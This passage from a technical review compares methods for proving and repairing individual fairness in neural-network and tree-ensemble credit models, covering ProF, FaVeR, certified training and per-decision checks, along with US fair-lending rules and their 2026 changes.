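The protected input x₁ ranges over [0, 8] and x₂ over [−1, 1], and everyone in this domain counts as similar. With plain intervals, h₁ and h₂ can each reach 14, so ProF must allow for a sum of 28. The solver changes both weights from −0.1 to −1/28, which keeps the lowest score at zero.

Symbolic bounds express the limits on each feature as a formula in the inputs. Here they are

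h₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2 and h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2.

When ProF adds the two formulas, the x₂ terms cancel and the sum is at most 1.4 × 8 + 8.4 = 19.6. The weights then only need to change to −1/19.6. The table compares both repairs with the smallest repair possible if the features were known exactly.

| Bounds on the features | Largest h₁ + h₂ | New weights | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 28 | −0.036 | 0.129 |
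| Symbolic bounds | 19.6 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| Exact features | 16 | −0.063 | 0.075 |

All three repairs give everyone the positive label, which is unavoidable in this example because the set of similar people is the whole domain. In a real dataset, the 100 sets cover only small parts of the domain, and the network can give different sets different labels.

Symbolic bounds make the optimisation harder because the unknown weights multiply unknown features, and a MILP solver can't handle such products. Ma and colleagues remove these products with linear programming duality. If both weights in the example are −a, multiplying the two formulas by a and the limit x₁ ≤ 8 by 1.4a, then adding the results, proves that the score is at least 1 − 19.6a. The multipliers a and 1.4a multiply only known numbers, so the solver can choose them together with the weights. Any multipliers that satisfy the dual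 constraints give a valid lower bound, so the proof remains sound.

Ma and colleagues also prove that symbolic bounds never require a larger change than plain intervals. In their experiments, the symbolic version changed the final layer less and produced more accurate networks.

### Repairs without a proof

Ma and colleagues compare ProF with three methods that offer no guarantee. One of them, attribute swapping, continues training on copies of the records with swapped attributes.

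*Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun et al., 2022) presents CARE, a method that adjusts only the hidden units that contribute most to unfairness. To find them, CARE fixes the output of one unit at a time and measures the average difference in scores between people who differ only in the protected attribute. It then searches for better weights for the top 10% of units, using 20 candidate solutions that each move towards the best solutions found so far. The search minimises a weighted sum of the error rate and the share of sampled people whose label depends on the protected attribute.

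In an example on the Adult dataset, CARE changed 13 units. The difference between men's and women's chances of a positive prediction fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. CARE accepts a repair if this group difference is small enough, so a successful repair can still leave counterexamples to individual fairness.

*Dissecting Global Search* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents GRFT, which both searches for counterexamples and repairs the network. The repair adds a penalty to the prediction error. For each training record, the penalty sums the differences between the person's score and the scores the same person would get with other values of the protected attributes.

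### Proved and measured fairness

Ma and colleagues repaired networks that either Biswas and Rajan or Kim and colleagues had used to test their verifiers. The table gives averages over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. A violation is a person whose label changes when their protected attribute changes.

| | Original | Swapping | CARE | GRFT | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in the repair set | 9.22% | 3.56% | 3.33% | 2.78% | 0% |
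| Violations in the full dataset | 10.56% | 4.13% | 4.54% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
| Violations in 100,000 sampled inputs | 4.79% | 1.90% | 3.49% | 1.31% | 0.33% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | – | −1.81 | −2.37 | −3.32 | −2.27 |
| Time per repair | – | about 1 s | 244 s | about 1 s | 18 s |

ProF's theorem guarantees the 0% in the first row, but only for the 100 people in each repair set and those similar to them. The other two rates are measurements, and they show that the repair usually, but not always, carries over to other people. After the repair for race on Adult, the label still depended on race for 1.48% of the dataset, or about 720 people, compared with 0.64% after GRFT.

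Finding no violations in the repair set is also weak evidence that the network treats everyone else fairly, because ProF adjusted the weights to fit these 100 people. When Ma and colleagues protected both race and age on COMPAS, the violation rate was zero on the repair set but 3.68% on the full dataset.

The 100,000 inputs are sampled at random from the whole domain. On average, Ma and colleagues' four search tools found 5% to 16% as many counterexamples after ProF's repair as before it, compared with 37% to 63% after GRFT's. For race on Adult, however, one tool still found 74% as many as in the original network.

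On German Credit, neither the measurements nor the search tools found violations after ProF. But the repaired networks' accuracy was 69.67%, about what they would get by giving everyone the same answer, so they may have stopped distinguishing between applicants. Quan and colleagues report that after another repair method, no tool found any counterexamples on German Credit or COMPAS because the networks gave the same output for every input.

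The comparison may also greatly understate what attribute swapping can do for a bank that still has its training data, though swapping still comes without a proof. Ma and colleagues gave each method at most 500 training records to preserve accuracy. Quan and colleagues instead retrained networks on the training data plus copies with the attribute swapped. Their search tool then found an average of 7,217 counterexamples per dataset, down from 305,820 in the original networks. CARE reduced the number only to 196,784, while GRFT's own repair reduced it to 2,851.

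### Several attributes and small tolerances

For attribute-flip fairness, a developer can also change how the network makes decisions without changing its weights. *FETA* (Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) gives people who share all unprotected attributes the decision that the majority of them would get. If the only protected attribute is a yes-or-no one, the two versions of a person may get different labels, and a fixed rule must break the tie.

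This approach doesn't cover similar people who also differ slightly in another attribute. Ma and colleagues tested six cases of this kind. On Adult, weekly working hours could differ by up to one. On Bank Marketing, the "duration" attribute could differ by up to one unit, and on German Credit, similar people's credit amounts lay within an interval of 100. The proof is more valuable here than in the attribute-flip experiments, because a repair set that allows a continuous range of values is infinite and can't be checked by running the network on every member. If only sex may change, two runs per person are enough.

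| | Original | Swapping | GRFT | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in the repair set | 4.67% | 4.83% | 1.50% | 0% |
| Violations in the full dataset | 6.68% | 4.53% | 2.04% | 0.52% |
| Violations in 100,000 sampled inputs | 7.69% | 4.44% | 2.60% | 0.59% |

Swapping did poorly, probably because it only trains the network to ignore the protected attribute. ProF again removed all violations from the repair set. Ma and colleagues estimated the other two rates for infinite sets of similar people by sampling from each set, so the true rates may be higher.

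Despite the chain argument, these networks can still give people different labels, because ProF enforces equal labels only within a set of similar people around each of 100 individuals. The border between labels can run anywhere outside those sets, but some fairness violations usually remain near it.

In seven further cases, Ma and colleagues protected two attributes at once. The original networks had violations for 23.86% of the repair set and 26.26% of the full dataset, and ProF reduced these rates to 0 and 1.85%. Across the experiments with tolerances or two attributes, ProF lowered accuracy by an average of 2.90 points, compared with 2.12 for swapping and 5.03 for GRFT.

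### FaVeR's repair loop

Biswas and Rajan suggested using a verifier's counterexamples to repair networks. Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues built on this idea in *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* (2025). Their method, FaVeR, searches the whole input domain for a counterexample, adjusts some of the weights and searches again.

The search combines a SAT solver, which chooses between logical alternatives, with a solver for convex constraints on real numbers. To find an x with 2x + 1 > 5 and either x < 1 or x < 4, the SAT solver might first choose x < 1. The convex solver reports a conflict, because 2x + 1 > 5 requires x > 2. The SAT solver then rules out this choice and tries x < 4, for which x = 3 is a solution. In a neural network, the alternatives are whether each ReLU unit is on or off.

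For each counterexample, FaVeR compares every unit's output for the two people. It selects the units whose difference is at least halfway between the smallest and largest differences, then adjusts them from the last layer backwards. If an adjustment lowers accuracy too much, FaVeR reverses it. According to Fayyazi and colleagues' slides, the loop stops when the network is fair or when every unit has had at most one adjustment.

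Fayyazi and colleagues' theorem that small adjustments always reduce the difference in scores between the two people doesn't hold in general. Their rule changes each incoming weight w of a selected unit by −c|w|, where c is a small positive number, so a negative weight becomes more negative. Suppose the score is −h, where h is 1 for one person and 0 for the other. With c = 0.1, the weight changes from −1 to −1.1, and the difference in scores grows from 1 to 1.1. Running the verifier again would reveal a failed repair, so this error alone doesn't invalidate the final verdicts.

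### What the 100% repair rate covers

Fayyazi and colleagues tested 26 networks on four datasets. Before repair, the solver classified three as fair and found counterexamples in the other 23. The reported 100% repair rate means that the solver found no counterexamples in any network after repair. Accuracy fell by about 1.1 points on average and by at most 2.3, and the runs took 0.2 to 140 seconds.

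The rate therefore counts solver verdicts on 26 networks. FaVeR's termination theorem guarantees that the loop stops, but not that the network is then fair, because the loop can run out of iterations or units to adjust while counterexamples remain. If the solver searches the domain completely, each successful verdict is a global proof, which is much stronger than ProF's guarantee for 100 people and those similar to them.

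Some of the results are hard to reconcile with such proofs. Fayyazi and colleagues also sampled pairs of similar people and measured how often their labels differed. In seven of the 26 networks, some pairs still received different labels after the repair, including 5.31% of pairs for the Adult network AC-2. For AC-4, which had passed the solver's fairness check without any repair, 1.67% of pairs received different labels. The sampled pairs may have been less alike than the pairs covered by the solver's condition, but the paper doesn't specify how alike they had to be.

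The fairness condition allowed a tolerance of 0.01 in the unprotected attributes. If these attributes can vary continuously, the chain argument implies that a globally fair network gives everyone with the same combination of categories the same label. The five repaired German Credit networks probably give everyone the same label, whatever their categories, because all five had an accuracy of exactly 69.33% and no disagreements among similar people.

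AC-2 is different because its accuracy after the repair is 82.2%, well above the roughly 76% that a constant answer would get. If its inputs are whole numbers, a tolerance of 0.01 allows no change, so the condition reduces to attribute-flip fairness. But FaVeR's proportional adjustments would set the weights on race to zero only by coincidence, and a network that still uses race rarely passes the full test. Running a separate verifier on the repaired weights would show whether AC-2 passes.

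Fayyazi and colleagues also ran an earlier repair method that finds new weights by solving a convex optimisation problem. This method repaired all the Adult networks but reduced their mean accuracy from 82.3% to 63.0%, compared with 80.1% after FaVeR. On Bank Marketing, it repaired only 60% of the networks, and mean accuracy fell from 88.1% to 27.9%.

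## Measured accuracy and running time, and which method fits which case

A bank that still has its training data can train a new network differently instead of repairing an unfair one. Zhang and Sun compared five training methods on the same six datasets: ordinary training, LCIFR, the MILP training of Benussi and colleagues, U-DIF (Wicker and colleagues' penalty on average unfairness in nearby populations) and their own method. They held back 20% of each dataset for testing. For each person in the test set, they changed the protected attribute and checked whether the predicted label stayed the same.

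The table shows four of the nine combinations of dataset and attribute.

| Dataset and measure | Constant answer | Ordinary | LCIFR | MILP | U-DIF | Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex), same label | 100% | 96.4% | 100% | 94.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Adult (sex), accuracy | 75.4% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| COMPAS (race), same label | 100% | 90.1% | 100% | 95.7% | 100% | 100% |
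| COMPAS (race), accuracy | 55.6% | 72.5% | 66.4% | 56.0% | 55.4% | 67.8% |
| Health (sex), same label | 100% | 64.1% | 99.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Health (sex), accuracy | 68.0% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 70.1% | 68.9% | 80.7% |
| Law School (sex), same label | 100% | 25.6% | 51.1% | 98.6% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Law School (sex), accuracy | 73.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 75.7% | 84.0% | 84.4% |

Across all nine combinations, mean accuracy was 80.8% for ordinary training, 80.2% for Zhang and Sun's method, 79.9% for LCIFR, 76.2% for U-DIF and 75.3% for MILP training. COMPAS accounts for about four fifths of the gap between Zhang and Sun's method and ordinary training. On Adult with sex as the protected attribute, the five methods differ by 0.2 percentage points, or about 13 people in a test set of 6,512, which is too few to rank the methods.

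U-DIF also kept every label on COMPAS, Health, Bank Marketing and German Credit, but its accuracy there was within about one point of always giving the same answer, so those networks probably give almost everyone the same label. MILP training did worse than ordinary training on some flip tests. When age changed on German Credit, 83.5% of people kept their label after MILP training, compared with 88.5% after ordinary training. MILP training narrows the gaps between scores, but people near the cutoff can still get different labels.

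The Law School figures are hard to believe as flip-test results, because they would mean that changing a student's recorded sex changes the prediction for three in four students in a network that is 84% accurate. The 51.1% for LCIFR is also exactly the percentage of Law School students for whom Ruoss and colleagues proved fairness under the rule that ignores only protected attributes. The accuracies of ordinary training on Adult, Health and Law School also match theirs to one decimal place. Zhang and Sun may therefore have compared certified percentages from the earlier paper with their own flip-test results. A certified percentage excludes everyone for whom the proof fails, including people the network treats fairly, so this comparison would make LCIFR and ordinary training look less fair than they are.

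The comparison does not include a network trained without the protected attribute. Such a network would pass every flip test by construction, so only its accuracy and training time would matter. On COMPAS, it would show whether the 4.8-point loss comes from ignoring race or from the training method. The flip test also does not measure the other properties that LCIFR, MILP training and U-DIF aim for, such as similar scores for people whose incomes differ slightly. Because it uses only test records, a perfect result does not rule out counterexamples elsewhere in the input domain.

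### Training time

On a server with an Nvidia T4 graphics processor, 100 passes through the Adult dataset took about 122 seconds with Zhang and Sun's method, 2% longer than ordinary training. LCIFR took about 497 seconds, probably because it trains the encoder and the classifier separately. One sentence in the paper gives the slower speed for Zhang and Sun's method, but the total times show that this sentence swaps the two methods' speeds.

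The 122 seconds do not include Fairify's proof for the starting network, which took 38 minutes on Adult, nearly 19 times as long as the training. A bank that always starts from the same weights would need that proof only once, but because of the gap in the preservation theorem, the proof does not guarantee anything about the trained network. LCIFR's training time also excludes its proofs for individual people. Zhang and Sun give no times for MILP training, which took Benussi and colleagues 5.9 hours on Adult with a smaller network.

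Larger networks were somewhat more accurate. Accuracy on Adult rose by up to 1.2 points with nine hidden layers instead of five, and the network with 8.4 million parameters reached 84.9%. A network with a single hidden layer of 16 units was only 0.09 points less accurate than the standard network, so a bank with data like Adult can use a network small enough for most verifiers and lose almost no accuracy.

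### Checking each decision

For attribute-flip fairness, a bank can check every decision exactly before it announces it. It runs the applicant's record x through the network once for each possible value of the protected attribute,

f(x, s₁), f(x, s₂), …, f(x, sₖ),

and compares the k labels. If they agree, the network treats this applicant fairly, by Zhang and Sun's definition of fairness for a single person. The check involves no approximation and needs neither a solver nor the weights. The bank doesn't even need to know the applicant's own value of s, because it tries all of them.

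If the labels disagree, the bank needs a fallback rule r(x) that does not use s. The complete procedure is then

h(x) = the common label if all k labels agree, and r(x) otherwise.

Since h depends only on x, it satisfies attribute-flip fairness for every possible applicant, even if f does not. One fallback is to average the k outputs and compare the mean with the cutoff. In the earlier hiring example, f gives the two people different labels in six of the 30 pairs. For an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, the output is 0.12 for a woman and −0.48 for a man. The mean is −0.18, so the firm would hire neither. In four of the six pairs, the firm would hire both people under this rule.

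A firm could also refer these applicants to a member of staff. In Zhang and Sun's tests of ordinary networks, changing a person's sex changed the label for 3.6% of people in Adult, and changing race changed it for 9.9% in COMPAS. A bank with 10,000 applicants like those in Adult would refer about 360 of them.

Running the network once for each value of the protected attribute takes little computation. One run of the standard network takes about 3,600 multiplications for a record with 13 attributes. Ten runs of the network with 8.4 million parameters take about 84 million, which an ordinary computer completes in well under a second. Ages from 18 to 90 need 73 runs, and a protected attribute that can take any value in a range needs a solver or interval bounds instead.

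### Protected attributes in US credit law

US lenders may not be allowed to use the protected attribute at all. Under *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the Regulation B that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction.

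On a plain reading, this rules out sex as an input, so a network that receives it appears to break the rule even if a verifier has proved that no decision depends on it. Lenders in the United States would therefore start by deleting these columns. Averaging and the decision-time check both use a network that takes sex as an input, although they ignore the applicant's actual sex. The regulation does not mention such procedures, and a lender would need legal advice before relying on them.

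The rules differ for age, which a statistically sound credit scoring system may use as long as it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. A verifier could test this condition by searching for two applicants, identical except for age, of whom the network approves the one under 62 and rejects the one aged 62 or over. A network that favours older applicants would pass this test but fail the usual attribute-flip test, which requires equal treatment at every age.

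US lenders must also judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards, so they could not use the German Credit column that combines sex and marital status.

Many lenders don't have the data, because the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars them from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with listed exceptions. For example, mortgage lenders must collect some of this information so that regulators can monitor them, and other lenders may ask for it to test their own compliance. A credit card issuer usually won't have this information, so it cannot train the full model that averaging requires or learn which other attributes predict race.

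The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* lets a lender keep the results of its self-tests confidential under certain conditions. The test must produce information that the lender could not obtain from its loan files, and the lender must take corrective action if a violation more likely than not occurred. Using fictitious applicants, including matched pairs, counts as self-testing, so running invented records through a model might qualify. Analysis done as part of processing an application does not count, which probably excludes the decision-time check. The protection does not apply in lawsuits filed solely under a state's fair-lending law.

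### Proxies after the 2026 rule change

Until 2026, Regulation B also covered neutral practices with discriminatory effects. The CFPB removed this "effects test" on April 22, 2026, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The amended text still covers neutral criteria that serve as proxies, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic.

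A network that learns on its own to use zip code as a proxy for race would therefore probably not violate the amended rule, though it might have violated the old one if the lender had no legitimate business justification. The amendment weakens the federal legal reason to use methods that limit proxies, such as SenSR or a distance that gives zip code little weight.

The change may not last. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued to overturn it in a federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the suit for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it is the second suit against the change.

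### Boosted trees

Many lenders use tree ensembles instead of neural networks. A decision tree compares attributes with thresholds, such as an income of $30,000, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. A boosted ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. Deletion, averaging, the decision-time check and randomised smoothing don't depend on any property of neural networks, so they work unchanged for trees. Methods that adjust weights by gradient descent, such as SenSR, can't be applied directly to trees, because changing a threshold slightly usually leaves the output the same.

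Trees have an advantage in proofs over the whole input domain. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) uses the fact that an ensemble divides the domain into a finite number of boxes and gives everyone in a box the same score. In the paper's example, three trees with three, four and two leaves give at most 24 boxes. An applicant with an income of 500, race code 1 and an age of 40 gets 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72 from the trees, which add up to 2.27, or a probability of about 0.91. Everyone else with an income from 300 to just under 600, a race code below 2 and an age under 50 gets the same score.

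BoxQTE, a tool by Zhao and colleagues for tree ensembles, uses an SMT solver to find pairs of boxes that contain similar people but have different labels. Each pair reveals a region of counterexamples. BoxQTE can be stopped at any time and gives a lower and an upper bound on the share of the domain that the ensemble treats fairly. Zhao and colleagues also adapted the method behind DeepGemini and FairQuant to trees, but the adaptation gave only lower bounds and scaled poorly. In a tree ensemble, the border between labels always follows the edges of boxes, so it cannot cross a box and leave it undecided, as it can in a neural network.

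Another tool, XCount, counts the boxes in which changing the protected attributes can change the score by more than a chosen margin. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, tested it on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. It was about ten times as fast as other counting methods. The count is approximate, but the user can choose an error limit and the probability that the count stays within it. XCount gives every box the same weight, regardless of its size or how many people it contains, so the count does not estimate how many applicants the ensemble treats unfairly. It is more useful for comparing versions of a model. For example, Naik and colleagues found that regularisation, which penalises complex trees, lowers the count.

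### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a large network pretrained on many tables. A bank can give some of these models its past records and a new application, and get a prediction without changing the weights. Deletion still works if the bank removes the column from both the past records and the new application. The decision-time check also works, as long as any random choices inside the model stay the same in all runs.

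Proofs about weights are harder to transfer, because the prediction also depends on the records the bank supplies. A certificate would have to cover both the weights and the records, and it would lapse whenever the bank added records. A bank that does no training of its own cannot use certified training.

### What each method costs

The table compares the main methods. "Same label" means that changing the protected attribute s does not change the decision. "Similar people" may differ slightly in other attributes as well as in s.

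| Method | What it guarantees | For whom | When the proof comes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Same label | Every possible applicant | Before training | Proxies remain, and accuracy may fall |
| Averaging over s | Same label | Every possible applicant | Before training | Needs s in the training data |
| Decision-time check | Same label | One applicant | At the decision | One run per value of s |
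| FairQuant | Same label | Part of the domain | After each training run | Up to 8 minutes, access to weights |
| BoxQTE (trees only) | Bounds on the share treated fairly | The whole domain | After each training run | Solver time, access to the trees |
| LCIFR | Same label for similar people | One applicant at a time | After training | Four times the training time |
| MILP training | Limited gap in scores | All pairs within a distance | After training | Hours of training, accuracy |
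| U-DIF | Limited average gap in scores | Populations near the data | After training | Accuracy, and the limit may be too low |
| 1-Lipschitz network | Score gap no larger than the distance | All pairs | Before training | Scores cannot change quickly |
| Randomised smoothing | Limited gap in scores | All pairs | Before use | About 10,000 runs per decision |
| ProF | Same label for similar people | People similar to 100 chosen ones | During repair | About 18 seconds, 2 points of accuracy |
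| Zhang and Sun | Same label, for the starting network only | Every possible applicant | Before training | 38 minutes for the proof on Adult |

For small networks on tabular data, the choice of method usually depends less on computing time than on accuracy, access to the weights and access to the protected attribute, except with MILP training. Running FairQuant for eight minutes every week takes seven hours a year, and the extra training time for LCIFR on Adult would come to about five and a half hours.

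FairQuant, BoxQTE and ProF require access to the model's internals, while averaging, smoothing and the decision-time check only require running it. Training any network that takes s as an input requires data that include s, even if a verifier later needs only the list of its possible values.

### A bought model

If a bank buys a model that it cannot retrain, it should first find out whether the model takes the protected attribute s as an input. If it doesn't, the model already satisfies attribute-flip fairness. If it does, the simplest solution is to enter the same value of s for everyone. This guarantees attribute-flip fairness for every input in the domain, takes one run of the model per applicant, and requires neither the weights nor anyone's true value of s.

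The choice of value affects the decisions, though. In the hiring example, entering "man" for every applicant would reject both people in all six disputed pairs, while entering "woman" would hire them all. Averaging falls in between. A bank can compare the accuracy of each option on past records. If it also wants to protect people who differ slightly in other attributes, and the seller discloses the model's weights, ProF can repair the model around selected records.

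### A small model trained in-house

A bank that trains its own small model can train it with and without the protected attribute and compare the accuracy. On the Adult dataset, the accuracy of Zhang and Sun's networks was within 0.1 points of that of ordinarily trained networks, whether the protected attribute was age, race or sex, which suggests that there is little accuracy to lose on that dataset.

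If proxies are the main concern, and the bank has the attribute and is allowed to use it, the bank can train the full model and average over s. It could also combine deletion with SenSR, but that would reduce accuracy more.

### A model retrained every week

Deletion, averaging and a fixed value of s suit frequent retraining, because their guarantees do not depend on the weights.

A FairQuant certificate lapses every week. Since a full proof is unlikely, the bank would have to set in advance the minimum certified share for releasing a new version.

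### Similar people who differ in other attributes

If similar people may also differ slightly in age or income, deleting s or fixing its value is not enough. The bank must decide whether to limit differences in scores or in decisions. For scores, a 1-Lipschitz network limits them for all applicants. For decisions, the chain argument rules out a useful guarantee over the whole domain, so the bank needs to check each applicant and have a fallback for people near the cutoff.

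When the attributes are whole numbers, that check may not need a solver. If weekly working hours may differ by at most one and sex may take two values, the network must be run on 3 × 2 = 6 records. Five attributes like working hours would give 3⁵ × 2 = 486 records, which is still easy. Ten would give 118,098, and an exact solver like the one in LCIFR becomes attractive.

### Several protected attributes

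A bank can delete several protected attributes as easily as one. For a decision-time check, combining them into one attribute, as Zhang and Sun do, is safer than testing them separately. Suppose a network approves a white woman, a white man and a Black woman with the same record, but rejects a Black man with that record. Changing only the white woman's sex or only her race reveals no problem, but changing both does. With two sexes and five races, separate tests take six runs per applicant and the combined test takes ten.

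Global proofs for single attributes do combine. If changing sex never changes a label for anyone, and neither does changing race, then

f(x, woman, white) = f(x, man, white) = f(x, man, Black).

The middle term is a different person, so the argument needs both proofs to cover the whole domain.

A proof also covers only the values that the verifier considered. Kim and colleagues reduced race on COMPAS to white and non-white, and age on German Credit and Bank Marketing to two categories. For a network that distinguishes five races, a verifier would have to compare the outputs for all five. What a proof covers also depends on the definition of fairness. The formula that Zhao and colleagues use also compares people who differ in only one of several protected attributes, while Athavale and colleagues' formula does not.

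### A large network

Solvers become impractical long before a network reaches millions of parameters. On a computer with two processors and 4 GB of memory, Fairify ran out of memory on COMPAS networks with 4,000 and 10,000 hidden units before it had checked a single box of inputs. FairQuant handled both networks, but on a very small input domain.

Deleting the protected attribute, the decision-time check and interval bounds for individual applicants all remain practical for a network with 8.4 million parameters. If the bank needs a proof over the whole domain and the network must keep the protected attribute, a smaller network is more realistic. On the Adult dataset, this would reduce accuracy by less than two percentage points.
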